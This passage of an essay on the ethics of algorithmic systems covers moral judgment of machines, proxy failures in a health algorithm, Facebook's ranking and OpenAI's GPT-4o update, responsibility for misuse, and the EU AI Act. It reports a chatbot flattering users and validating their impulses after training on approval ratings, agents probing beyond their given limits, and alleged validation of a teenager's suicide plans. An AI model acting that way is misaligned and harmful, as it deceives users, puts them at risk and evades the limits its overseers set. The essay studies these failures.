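In the tsunami story, participants judged a politician who gambled more favourably than an algorithm that did the same, whether the gamble failed or succeeded. They judged the two about equally for taking the safe option. In another story, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. Participants saw the accident as more harmful when the car had no driver. But in some cases, such as when an employer's decision was biased, they tended to judge a human more harshly than an algorithm.

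To find a pattern, the researchers fitted a simple model to more than 27,000 responses:

W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI

W, H and I are how wrong, harmful and intentional a participant thought the action was, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term allows intention to matter more when the harm is greater. The model also adjusts for participants who are generally strict or lenient.

| Agent | b₁ (harm) | b₂ (intention) | b₃ (harm × intention) |
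|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.37 | −0.16 | 0.35 |
| Human | 0.21 | −0.14 | 0.54 |

For a completely unintended action, going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.37 to the wrongness of a machine's action but only 0.21 to a human's. If the harm is extreme, going from no intention to full intention adds about 0.20 for a machine and 0.40 for a human. (The negative b₂ means that intention counts in favour of an action that does no harm.)

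Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, a contrast their book describes as a simplification. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo calls intent irrelevant to how people judge machines. Their coefficients support a weaker claim, since intention still matters about half as much for a machine as for a human when the harm is extreme.

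The evidence has other limits. The participants read short stories rather than watched real accidents, and all lived in one country. The model treats harm and intention as separate inputs, although participants' ratings of both changed when they read about a machine. The researchers call this a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people who use it consider untrue.

They also repeated an earlier experiment by Malle and colleagues (2015), in which people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train to kill one person instead of four, but blamed a robot for not doing so. With 200 participants, they found a slight difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. A follow-up from Hidalgo's group, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), examines whether people judge the two differently because of how much agency and experience they perceive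 in each.

Even a perfect replication would not show that machines *should* be judged by outcomes. Hidalgo and colleagues say that their book describes how people judge machines, not how they should. People may be making a mistake when they forgive a driver who swerves to avoid a tree and injures a pedestrian, and condemn a car that does the same. Their judgments also do not change how badly the pedestrian is hurt.

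Philosophers use intuitions as evidence, as in the case of the two bomber pilots, so a widespread intuition deserves some attention. But it also needs a supporting reason. One possible reason is that a car has no intentions, so only its behaviour and the results can be judged. That reason doesn't apply to the car's designers, who do have intentions, and readers of the stories about driverless cars were not asked about the designers.

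A consequentialist uses the findings differently, because people's reactions also have effects. Hidalgo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors. If patients reject it after hearing of one bad error, more of them will get the wrong diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should consider that reaction, even if it thinks the reaction is unreasonable.

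### Values that arise between a technology and society

Judging a system by the sum of its effects requires someone to say what the system does and how good or bad that is. Some scholars of science and technology argue that neither is settled when designers finish their work. According to the co-production view, associated with Sheila Jasanoff, technology and society shape each other, and a technology's values arise from that exchange. On this view, designers cannot insert values beforehand, because code has no moral meaning until people use it, respond to it and interpret its results.

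Lambrecht and Tucker's (2019) study of job advertising shows why someone might hold this view. An advertisement for careers in science and engineering, explicitly meant to be gender-neutral, reached fewer women than men on a social network. The network auctioned its advertising space, and showing the advertisement to young women cost more because other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach them. An engineer who searched the code for a preference for men might have found nothing, because the gap came from the auction together with the other advertisers' bids.

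Users can also change a system directly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Hidalgo and colleagues recount that within sixteen hours people had taught it to deny the Holocaust and Microsoft had to shut it down. Its designers had not programmed it to do this, though they had built it to learn from strangers.

Defenders of co-production use this argument against van de Poel's idea of embodied values. He can answer that his account of AI systems already includes people and the rules they follow, and that he sees design as continuing after release. Much of the disagreement is then about whether "embodied" is a good word for something that depends on so many people. The co-production view is right that rewriting code may not be enough to change a system's effects, but that doesn't mean designers have little control over them. The social network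 could have changed how its auction treated job advertisements, and Microsoft could have limited what Tay learned.

The stronger claim, that a system has only the values people attribute to it, is harder to accept because it implies that nothing is wrong until somebody complains. Women who never saw the job advertisement lost an opportunity before anyone noticed the pattern or called it biased.

A more modest version of this view holds that people's understanding of values can change. In the 1970s, for example, people came to think that respect for persons required doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. New technologies can prompt similar changes, so designers who add up a system's effects may leave out something that people will later think important. Co-production helps to explain how people came to see informed consent as essential, but a patient whose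 doctor experimented on her without asking in 1950 already had grounds for complaint.

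## Whether a benign purpose guarantees benign effects

Good intentions don't guarantee good results, as van de Poel's example of a badly designed pacemaker shows. A doctor who experimented on a patient in 1950 without asking her may well have hoped to find a cure. People who accept that good intentions aren't enough may still expect designers who mean well and test their work to avoid serious harm, barring bad luck or misuse.

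Three well-known failures suggest that a benign purpose does not guarantee benign effects. A health algorithm had the wrong target from the start. A chatbot began to flatter people after its makers trained it partly on users' ratings. Facebook tried to encourage conversation between friends, but publishers and political parties found they could do well by making people angry. Most people would approve of the designers' stated aims, and each system seemed to be working by the usual measures.

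### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide whom to consider for them. By industry estimates, such algorithms assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these algorithms and found that it systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were.

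Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but this group had its inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' medical records. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, with a score for each patient in each year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

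The algorithm's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race. It took insurance claims from one year and predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the next. Cost was therefore its proxy for need. To see why this went unnoticed, consider what it means for a score to be equally accurate for both groups:

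E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the score, Y is some outcome, and E[Y | R, Black] is the average outcome among Black patients with that score. The equation roughly held when Y was cost. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 and white patients' $4,995. Anyone who checked the algorithm only against costs would therefore have found little wrong with it, but the equation failed when Y was the number of chronic conditions.

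The two results differ because Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport, childcare or time off work. Discrimination and mistrust may also keep people from getting care. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor were significantly more likely to accept recommended preventive care.

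Suppose Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, each have four chronic conditions, and that proper treatment for one condition costs $3,000 a year. Carol lives near a clinic and gets all the care she needs. Denise works shifts and has no car, so she gets only two-thirds of it. Their costs are

Carol: 4 × $3,000 × 1 = $12,000

Denise: 4 × $3,000 × ⅔ = $8,000

Suppose also that an algorithm predicts these costs perfectly, and that the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000. Carol gets a nurse and Denise does not, although they are equally ill. Denise would need six conditions to qualify, since 6 × $3,000 × ⅔ = $12,000. She would then have the same predicted cost as Carol but two more conditions. A more accurate prediction of cost couldn't help her, because this one is already perfect. The algorithm doesn't need data on her race to produce this result, since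 her missed appointments appear in the claims as lower spending.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a different target would help. They trained three new algorithms in the same way, again without race, on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total costs, the second the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, which better care might avoid, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

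| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The algorithm missed some expensive patients but identified more illness. In a separate simulation, the researchers used the original scores and replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

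Doctors had the final say over many patients, but they corrected the scores very little. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each score band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

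When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then began working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version for future release.

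The study is seven years old and describes the algorithm as it was then, but its explanation isn't specific to that product, because cost was the usual target across the industry. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that designers should work out what causes the patterns in their data before relying on them. A designer who had drawn a causal diagram with an arrow from illness to cost would have had to ask what else affects cost, and access to care is an obvious answer. The same exercise raises a doubt about the new target, because if Denise rarely sees a doctor, some of her conditions may be undiagnosed, and counting diagnoses could still understate how ill she is.

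### An update that flattered users

The health algorithm's bias did not depend on patients' reactions to it, but users' reactions helped cause a fault in GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI updated the model that month and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was too eager to please. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such behaviour, known as sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

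OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such an update. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then give it prompts, score its answers using several "reward signals", and adjust it to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

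Thumbs-down ratings are useful because they usually mean that something has gone wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to put his savings into a restaurant that has no customers. An honest reply points out the risk, and a flattering one praises his courage. The main signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the total reward is

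reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × approval

The honest reply scores higher at w = 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66), but the flattering reply scores higher at w = 0.4 (0.72 to 0.68). The order reverses when w passes one-third. Training then makes flattery more likely, even if nobody wants the system to flatter and although the main signal still scores the honest reply higher.

The real update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, did not show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT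 changes over time.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's general behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Both kinds of test gave good results. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

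The trial with users could not make up for this. It relied on users' ratings, which of two answers they preferred and how much they used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn good ratings, so a model that earned them by flattery would pass. The health algorithm had a similar problem, because its designers and the wider industry judged such algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

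OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, thought that this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite their unease because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In its account of 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' reactions are good. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early and to announce even small changes.

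OpenAI had also learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A flattering answer can do real damage to someone considering whether to leave a marriage, though it may only annoy someone asking about a recipe. The update's effects therefore depended partly on a use that the company had not prioritized.

The promised changes address the fault OpenAI had found. They would probably not have caught a quite different habit that OpenAI's training reinforced before the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which agents probed beyond the limits they had been given.

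### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would now design its News Feed to help people interact more with friends and family. The News Feed was the personalised list of posts where people spent most of their time on the platform. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that such interaction was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

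Facebook then needed a measure of "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, report the points that the company used:

| What a user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked a post | 1 |
| Reacted with an emoji, reshared a post without adding text, or replied to an invitation | 5 |
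| Wrote a significant comment, message or reshare, or sent an RSVP | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the points by different amounts for friends, strangers and members of the same group. It then arranged the News Feed to generate as many points as possible.

The points reflected how much people responded, but not whether the exchange did them any good. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 about the success of a BuzzFeed post on things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued about race. If every comment counted as significant and no share included text, the post earned

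16,000 × 30 + 13,000 × 5 = 545,000 points

before any multipliers, or as much as 545,000 likes. A row between strangers could therefore look very meaningful.

Peretti said that BuzzFeed struggled to reach people with its videos and articles on self-care and animals, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook and had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took the complaint seriously. They found that publishers and parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

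In April 2019 two of the company's researchers reported what European parties had told them. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Politicians have reason to blame Facebook for their own nastiness, so these reports are imperfect evidence. Still, the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and they described the same incentive as Peretti.

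The change also did some good. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

### The company's reply and the evidence from outside

Facebook did not accept that it had divided society. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to identify and reduce the damage.

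Stone's answer is fair but incomplete, because a ranking change can make posts angrier without having caused a country's divisions. The better question is how much of the anger the ranking caused. About fourteen months after the change, Nieman Lab reported figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive subjects such as abortion and guns did well and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages, but it added that such content might have risen anyway. Another firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, though the clashes themselves could account for much of the increase.

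*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compared what people saw before and after the 2018 change and found that it profoundly changed the balance between political and other posts. This supports the claim that the ranking mattered, although the study measured how much political content people saw, not how angry it was.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) collects evidence on engagement more generally. Several leaked Facebook analyses found that highly engaging posts about politics and health tended to be low quality. In a study of Mexican front-page news from 2021, articles that drew many more emotional reactions had 10% to 21% more reshares, and "angry" had the largest effect.

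But removing engagement ranking altogether may make things worse. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of "untrustworthy" content among the posts they saw rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This is evidence against the idea that Facebook could have avoided harm simply by not ranking posts. It doesn't vindicate the 2018 points, though, because a chronological feed turns off everything the ranking does, good and bad.

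Smaller changes worked better. In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the boost its formula gave to posts about politics and health that were likely to draw comments and shares as people passed them on. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Facebook also eventually set the weight on "angry" reactions to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence but were as active as before.

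Facebook went further in 2021 and tried to show people less political content. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* found that a change made that February cut the number of political posts by only about half a per cent and did not alter their share of the feed. The effect seems to have been larger over a longer period. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to news pages fell over those years while reactions to sports, entertainment and retail pages did not. In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, stopped giving news and politics lower priority.

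### Goodhart's law

All three systems used proxies, but the proxies failed for different reasons. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities use it to control something. People now usually quote a broader version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

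Facebook's ranking fits the law well. Before 2018, comments may have been a reasonable sign that friends were talking. Once posts with more comments reached more people, publishers and political parties had a reason to provoke comments, and the number of comments became a less reliable sign of friendly conversation.

In OpenAI's case, a thumbs-up was probably a fair sign of quality among ordinary answers, because most answers that people disliked were unhelpful or wrong. Training then reinforced whatever earned approval, including agreeing with people. The model began to produce different answers, so approval became a less reliable sign of quality without users having to change.

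The health algorithm doesn't fit the law in the same way, because its proxy was biased before anyone made it a target. Denise's care would have cost less than Carol's even if nobody had built an algorithm. With the algorithm, a hospital began to use that difference to decide who got a nurse.

The remedies therefore differ. A better target removed most of the bias from the health algorithm, because measuring patients' illness does not change how ill they are. OpenAI could give approval less weight and test for flattery separately. Facebook had a harder task, because the people it was trying to influence could see what it rewarded and adapt. If it had rewarded long comments instead of many, some publishers would have learned to provoke long ones. However good its first formula was, Facebook needed to keep checking what its rewards encouraged.

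Mökander (2021), in *On the Limits of Design*, argues that even a benign attempt to steer a society can have results that are hard to predict, because its people know things that no designer knows and their responses feed back into the system. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between orders that people construct and orders that arise from many people's separate actions. A society is largely the second kind. Mökander thinks people can go on designing, but should expect technology and society to keep changing each other and should leave room for that.

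### Merton's causes

Goodhart's law describes what happens to measures. The sociologist Robert Merton asked in 1936 why people fail to anticipate the consequences of what they do, and gave five reasons:

1. They lack knowledge that they would need.
2. They make an error, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again.
3. They want an immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow.
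4. They hold values that seem to require the action, whatever its consequences.
5. They make a public prediction, and people change their behaviour because of it.

The health algorithm is mainly a case of error. Predicting cost was standard practice, and by the usual measures it worked. Ignorance is a weaker explanation because, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, researchers had known of the connection between race and lower spending for at least two decades, though someone still had to think of looking for it in the algorithm's scores.

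OpenAI's decision fits Merton's point about immediate results. The company had long discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its testers had noticed something odd, but it gave more weight to users' immediate reactions. It also made the error of relying on users' approval because that had been a useful sign in the past.

Facebook's case resembles Merton's public prediction. Although the company published no forecast, publishers learned from its ranking what would succeed and changed their posts to match. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that Facebook did not understand how the change might backfire. That is a plausible explanation of the decision in January 2018, but it cannot explain the decisions Facebook made after its own researchers had described the problem.

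By then, the effects were no longer unanticipated, although they may still have been unintended. Merton's causes help explain why someone didn't foresee a harm, and not foreseeing it can be an excuse. But once managers know about the harm, they are in the position of the tactical bomber and have to justify going ahead.

Merton's remaining cause, action required by people's values, suggests that a good purpose can make harm more likely, because people who are sure that they are doing good may feel less need to check. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, examined 99 contributions to conferences on AI and data science for social good and concluded that the researchers did not ask often enough who defines the problem and what side effects the solution may have. She proposes "ethics pen-testing", in which a team tries to show how its own well-meant project could do harm before anyone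 outside the team shows it. The term comes from computer security, where people attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

### What a good purpose contributes

The three cases show that a benign purpose doesn't guarantee benign effects. But they are famous because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often good purposes lead to good results. A well-meant system may still be more likely to turn out well than an ill-meant one. Alder's designers, who wanted to exclude a minority, would have regarded the gap between Black and white patients as a success.

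A purpose also determines what counts as a fault. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with patients' illness because it was supposed to find people with complex health needs. If the manufacturer had wanted only to predict spending, the same scores would have been nearly correct, and the researchers would have had to criticise the goal instead. Peretti likewise judged Facebook's ranking formula by the company's stated purpose when he wrote that it was not rewarding content that drove meaningful interactions.

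This works only if somebody turns the purpose into a test that is separate from the target. OpenAI had written down that its models should not be sycophantic, but no release test checked for it. If the company had asked people to judge whether the new model told users unwelcome truths, it might have caught the problem before the release. The hospital data already contained blood pressure readings and laboratory results that could serve as such a test, but it was outside researchers who applied it.

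A good purpose also gives designers a reason to correct the faults they find. The manufacturer of the health algorithm checked the findings instead of disputing them, and started work on a better target. OpenAI withdrew its update three days after finishing the rollout. A company indifferent to its users' welfare might have kept a model that users rated highly. These reactions are some evidence that the companies meant what they said about their aims, though public criticism can also persuade a company to act.

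A benign purpose gives a company a reason to fix harmful effects, but the strength of that reason depends on what else the company wants. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on such effects, proposed extending a fix that had worked for political and health posts to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", had begun as a way to measure whether Facebook was serving its purpose. By 2020, a likely drop in MSI could count against a change that served that purpose better.

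### Whether the purposes were benign at all

Someone may object that these cases don't show what benign purposes lead to, because all three companies also wanted to make money. On this view, the pursuit of profit caused the harm and the stated purposes were mostly for show. A truly benign purpose might still guarantee benign effects, or nearly so.

The objection applies most strongly to Facebook. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and internal memos show that the company feared people would eventually leave. An employee in a training video mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, but also warned that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The motives were therefore mixed from the beginning. Zuckerberg's concern about engagement also helps explain why the company was slow to adopt some of the fixes.

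But profit is a poor explanation of the original mistake. A charity that wanted friends to talk to each other would also have needed a way to recognise conversation among billions of posts, and might well have counted comments. Publishers would have had just as much reason to provoke comments. Facebook's data scientists later found that removing the weight on "angry" reactions did not make people less active, so profit cannot explain why the company kept it as long as it did. The company may have wrongly feared that removing it would reduce activity, which would be another of Merton's errors.

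OpenAI's motives are harder to separate. A chatbot that people like is good for business, and the company launched the update because the users who tried it reacted well. But pleasing users is also part of helping them. A non-profit developer would want to know what users thought of its answers too, and rating buttons would give it the same biased signal.

The health algorithm is the clearest example of how a benign purpose can fail to guarantee benign effects. The programme was partly meant to save money, so cost was a reasonable thing to predict. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed and used similar algorithms. These organisations had no shareholders, and many of them presumably wanted only to find the patients who needed help. If they used past spending to identify those patients, they too would have passed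 over Denise.

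## Who answers for uses the designers did not intend

Denise missed out on a nurse even though the hospital used the health algorithm much as its manufacturer expected. Designers have a better excuse when someone uses their system in a way they never planned or had expressly forbidden. They can say that the user chose to do it and should answer for it.

### Whether a user's free choice ends the maker's responsibility

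The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this excuse its classic form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They observed that people looking for the cause of a harm usually trace it back to a free, informed and deliberate act and go no further. If a man buys a kitchen knife and kills his brother with it, people say that he, not the shop, caused the death. There is good reason to stop there, because if everyone who made a crime possible shared responsibility for it, shops would have to question every customer who wanted a knife.

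But suppose the man tells the shopkeeper what he wants the knife for. He still chooses freely, yet few people would excuse a shopkeeper who sold it to him. So a buyer's free choice is not enough to clear the seller, because what the seller could foresee also matters.

Foreseeability alone would make people responsible for too much. Carmakers know that some of their customers will drive drunk next year, but few people blame them for every drunken crash. A maker's responsibility also depends on what it could do about the misuse and at what cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm they should expect without it. Few safeguards stop all misuse, so a maker can adapt his test by counting only the harm that a safeguard would prevent. It should then add the safeguard if

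B < n × r × L

Here B is the safeguard's yearly cost, n is the number of harmful uses the maker expects, r is the share of those uses the safeguard would stop, and L is the average harm per harmful use.

Suppose a firm sells an app for editing photographs, and expects people to use it 1,000 times a year to make humiliating pictures of someone they know. Each picture does harm that a court would value at £5,000. A filter would cost £200,000 a year, including the value of the harmless edits it would block by mistake. If it stopped 60% of the humiliating pictures, it would prevent

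1,000 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £3,000,000

of harm, and leaving it out would be negligent. If people could get round it so easily that it stopped only 2%, it would prevent £100,000 of harm, and the firm could reasonably do without it. The misuse is equally foreseeable in both cases and the users choose just as freely. Nobody can price humiliation exactly, but the firm doesn't need an exact price to see that the first filter is worth having.

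Profit also matters, although it isn't part of Hand's test. If the firm charges for each picture, it earns money from the humiliating ones. That income weakens any objection by the firm to paying for the damage, though it doesn't make those pictures easier to foresee or prevent. It also gives the firm a motive not to look closely at what its customers do. A volunteer who writes the same program and gives it away has no such income, but she still has a reason to add a filter if it would take her an afternoon.

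Many programmers reject this reasoning. David Gray Widder, who studied open-source contributors, reports in Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn’t just how you build it* that they often disclaim responsibility by saying they only provide a neutral tool. The free software movement holds as a principle that people should be free to run a program for any purpose. Widder answers, much as Klenk would, that how engineers build a tool affects how people use it. He adds that nearly all deepfakes online are nonconsensual pornography of women. When a tool's most common use is harmful, it is hard to describe that use as a departure from the tool's purpose.

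Holding the maker responsible does not make the user any less to blame. A court that awards damages has to divide a fixed sum between them, but blame does not have to be divided. A man who stabs his brother is just as guilty if the shopkeeper who sold him the knife knew about his plan.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

AI systems usually have more than one maker. Suppose a tutoring company licenses a language model from one firm and a content filter from another, and sells the combined product to a school district. The product then gives an eleven-year-old pupil dangerous dieting advice. The model's maker had relied on the filter to catch such advice. The filter's maker had tuned it for adults because nobody had mentioned children. The tutoring company had assumed the district would set an age limit, and the district had assumed a product for schools was safe for pupils.

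In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to say who is responsible. Each of the four organisations made a small mistake that would have done no harm on its own, and none seems to deserve blame for the whole result. A court could make all four jointly liable, which would compensate the pupil but might make the least careless one pay most of the bill. It would be better to decide beforehand whose job it is to check that the parts work together for the people who will use them.

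In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented, so it may be unfair to blame anyone. The tutoring example is not a responsibility gap, because each of the four organisations could have avoided the harm by asking a simple question.

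Critics of this argument can reply that people choose to release machines they cannot predict. Microsoft didn't know what Tay would say, but it knew that Tay would learn from strangers on Twitter, so it can be held responsible for taking that risk. This reply is less convincing when the risk was small and worth taking, since even a careful maker will sometimes release a system that hurts somebody. There may then be nobody to blame, though the law can still require the maker to pay, just as employers often have to compensate injured workers whether or not they were careless.

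Misuse rarely leaves this kind of gap, because somebody has usually acted on purpose. The danger is instead that the maker and the user will blame each other.

### How the EU defines purpose and misuse

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between makers, which it calls providers, and the organisations that deploy their systems. Two of its definitions determine much of what a provider must do.

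A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation all count as evidence of it. A firm that advertises its system to recruiters therefore cannot rely on having written "not for recruitment" in the manual.

*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The user need not have done anything wrong. For example, a tired receptionist misuses a system in this sense when she trusts a warning light she has misunderstood.

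The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is "high-risk". The Act lists sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, so Alder's and Birch's programs for rejecting job applicants would ordinarily qualify. Providers of high-risk systems must also account for foreseeable misuse when they assess risks, describe known dangers in the instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Birch, for example, might intend its program to advise a recruiter who reads every application. If Birch can expect busy employers to let the program reject applications that nobody has read, it has to address that use too.

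An employer can also take over the provider's duties. Suppose a company buys a program for summarising documents and uses it to rank job applicants. This changes the program's intended purpose and makes it a high-risk system, so under the Act the company becomes its provider. The original maker must normally give the company information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its program was not to be turned into a high-risk system. A prohibition in the terms can therefore reduce the maker's duties, even if the maker could have guessed that some customers would ignore it.

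These rules are not yet fully in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. According to a National Law Review article of that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

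### Models without a particular purpose

The definitions work well for a program that sorts job applications, but they are harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can draft a letter, write software and comfort someone after a divorce. If its intended purpose is everything it can do, its provider would have to prepare for every sensitive use. If its intended purpose is just "to assist users", hardly any use departs from it, so very little counts as misuse. A provider could also exclude every sensitive use in its terms while knowing that millions of people will ignore them.

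The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on what a model can do. Providers must document these models and give information to the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

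This makes providers consider more than their own plans, but it is imprecise. The amount of computation does not show whether a chatbot's users are lonely teenagers or tax accountants, and a smaller model in a popular app may do more harm than a larger one that only engineers use. The rules also address large-scale risks, so they do little to help a family find out who is responsible for what happened to one person.

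### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. According to Carrier Management (2025), their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

The family argues that ChatGPT worked as OpenAI designed it to. Adam first used it for homework, then began to confide in it. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family describes his death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It alleges that ChatGPT validated his plans and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide.

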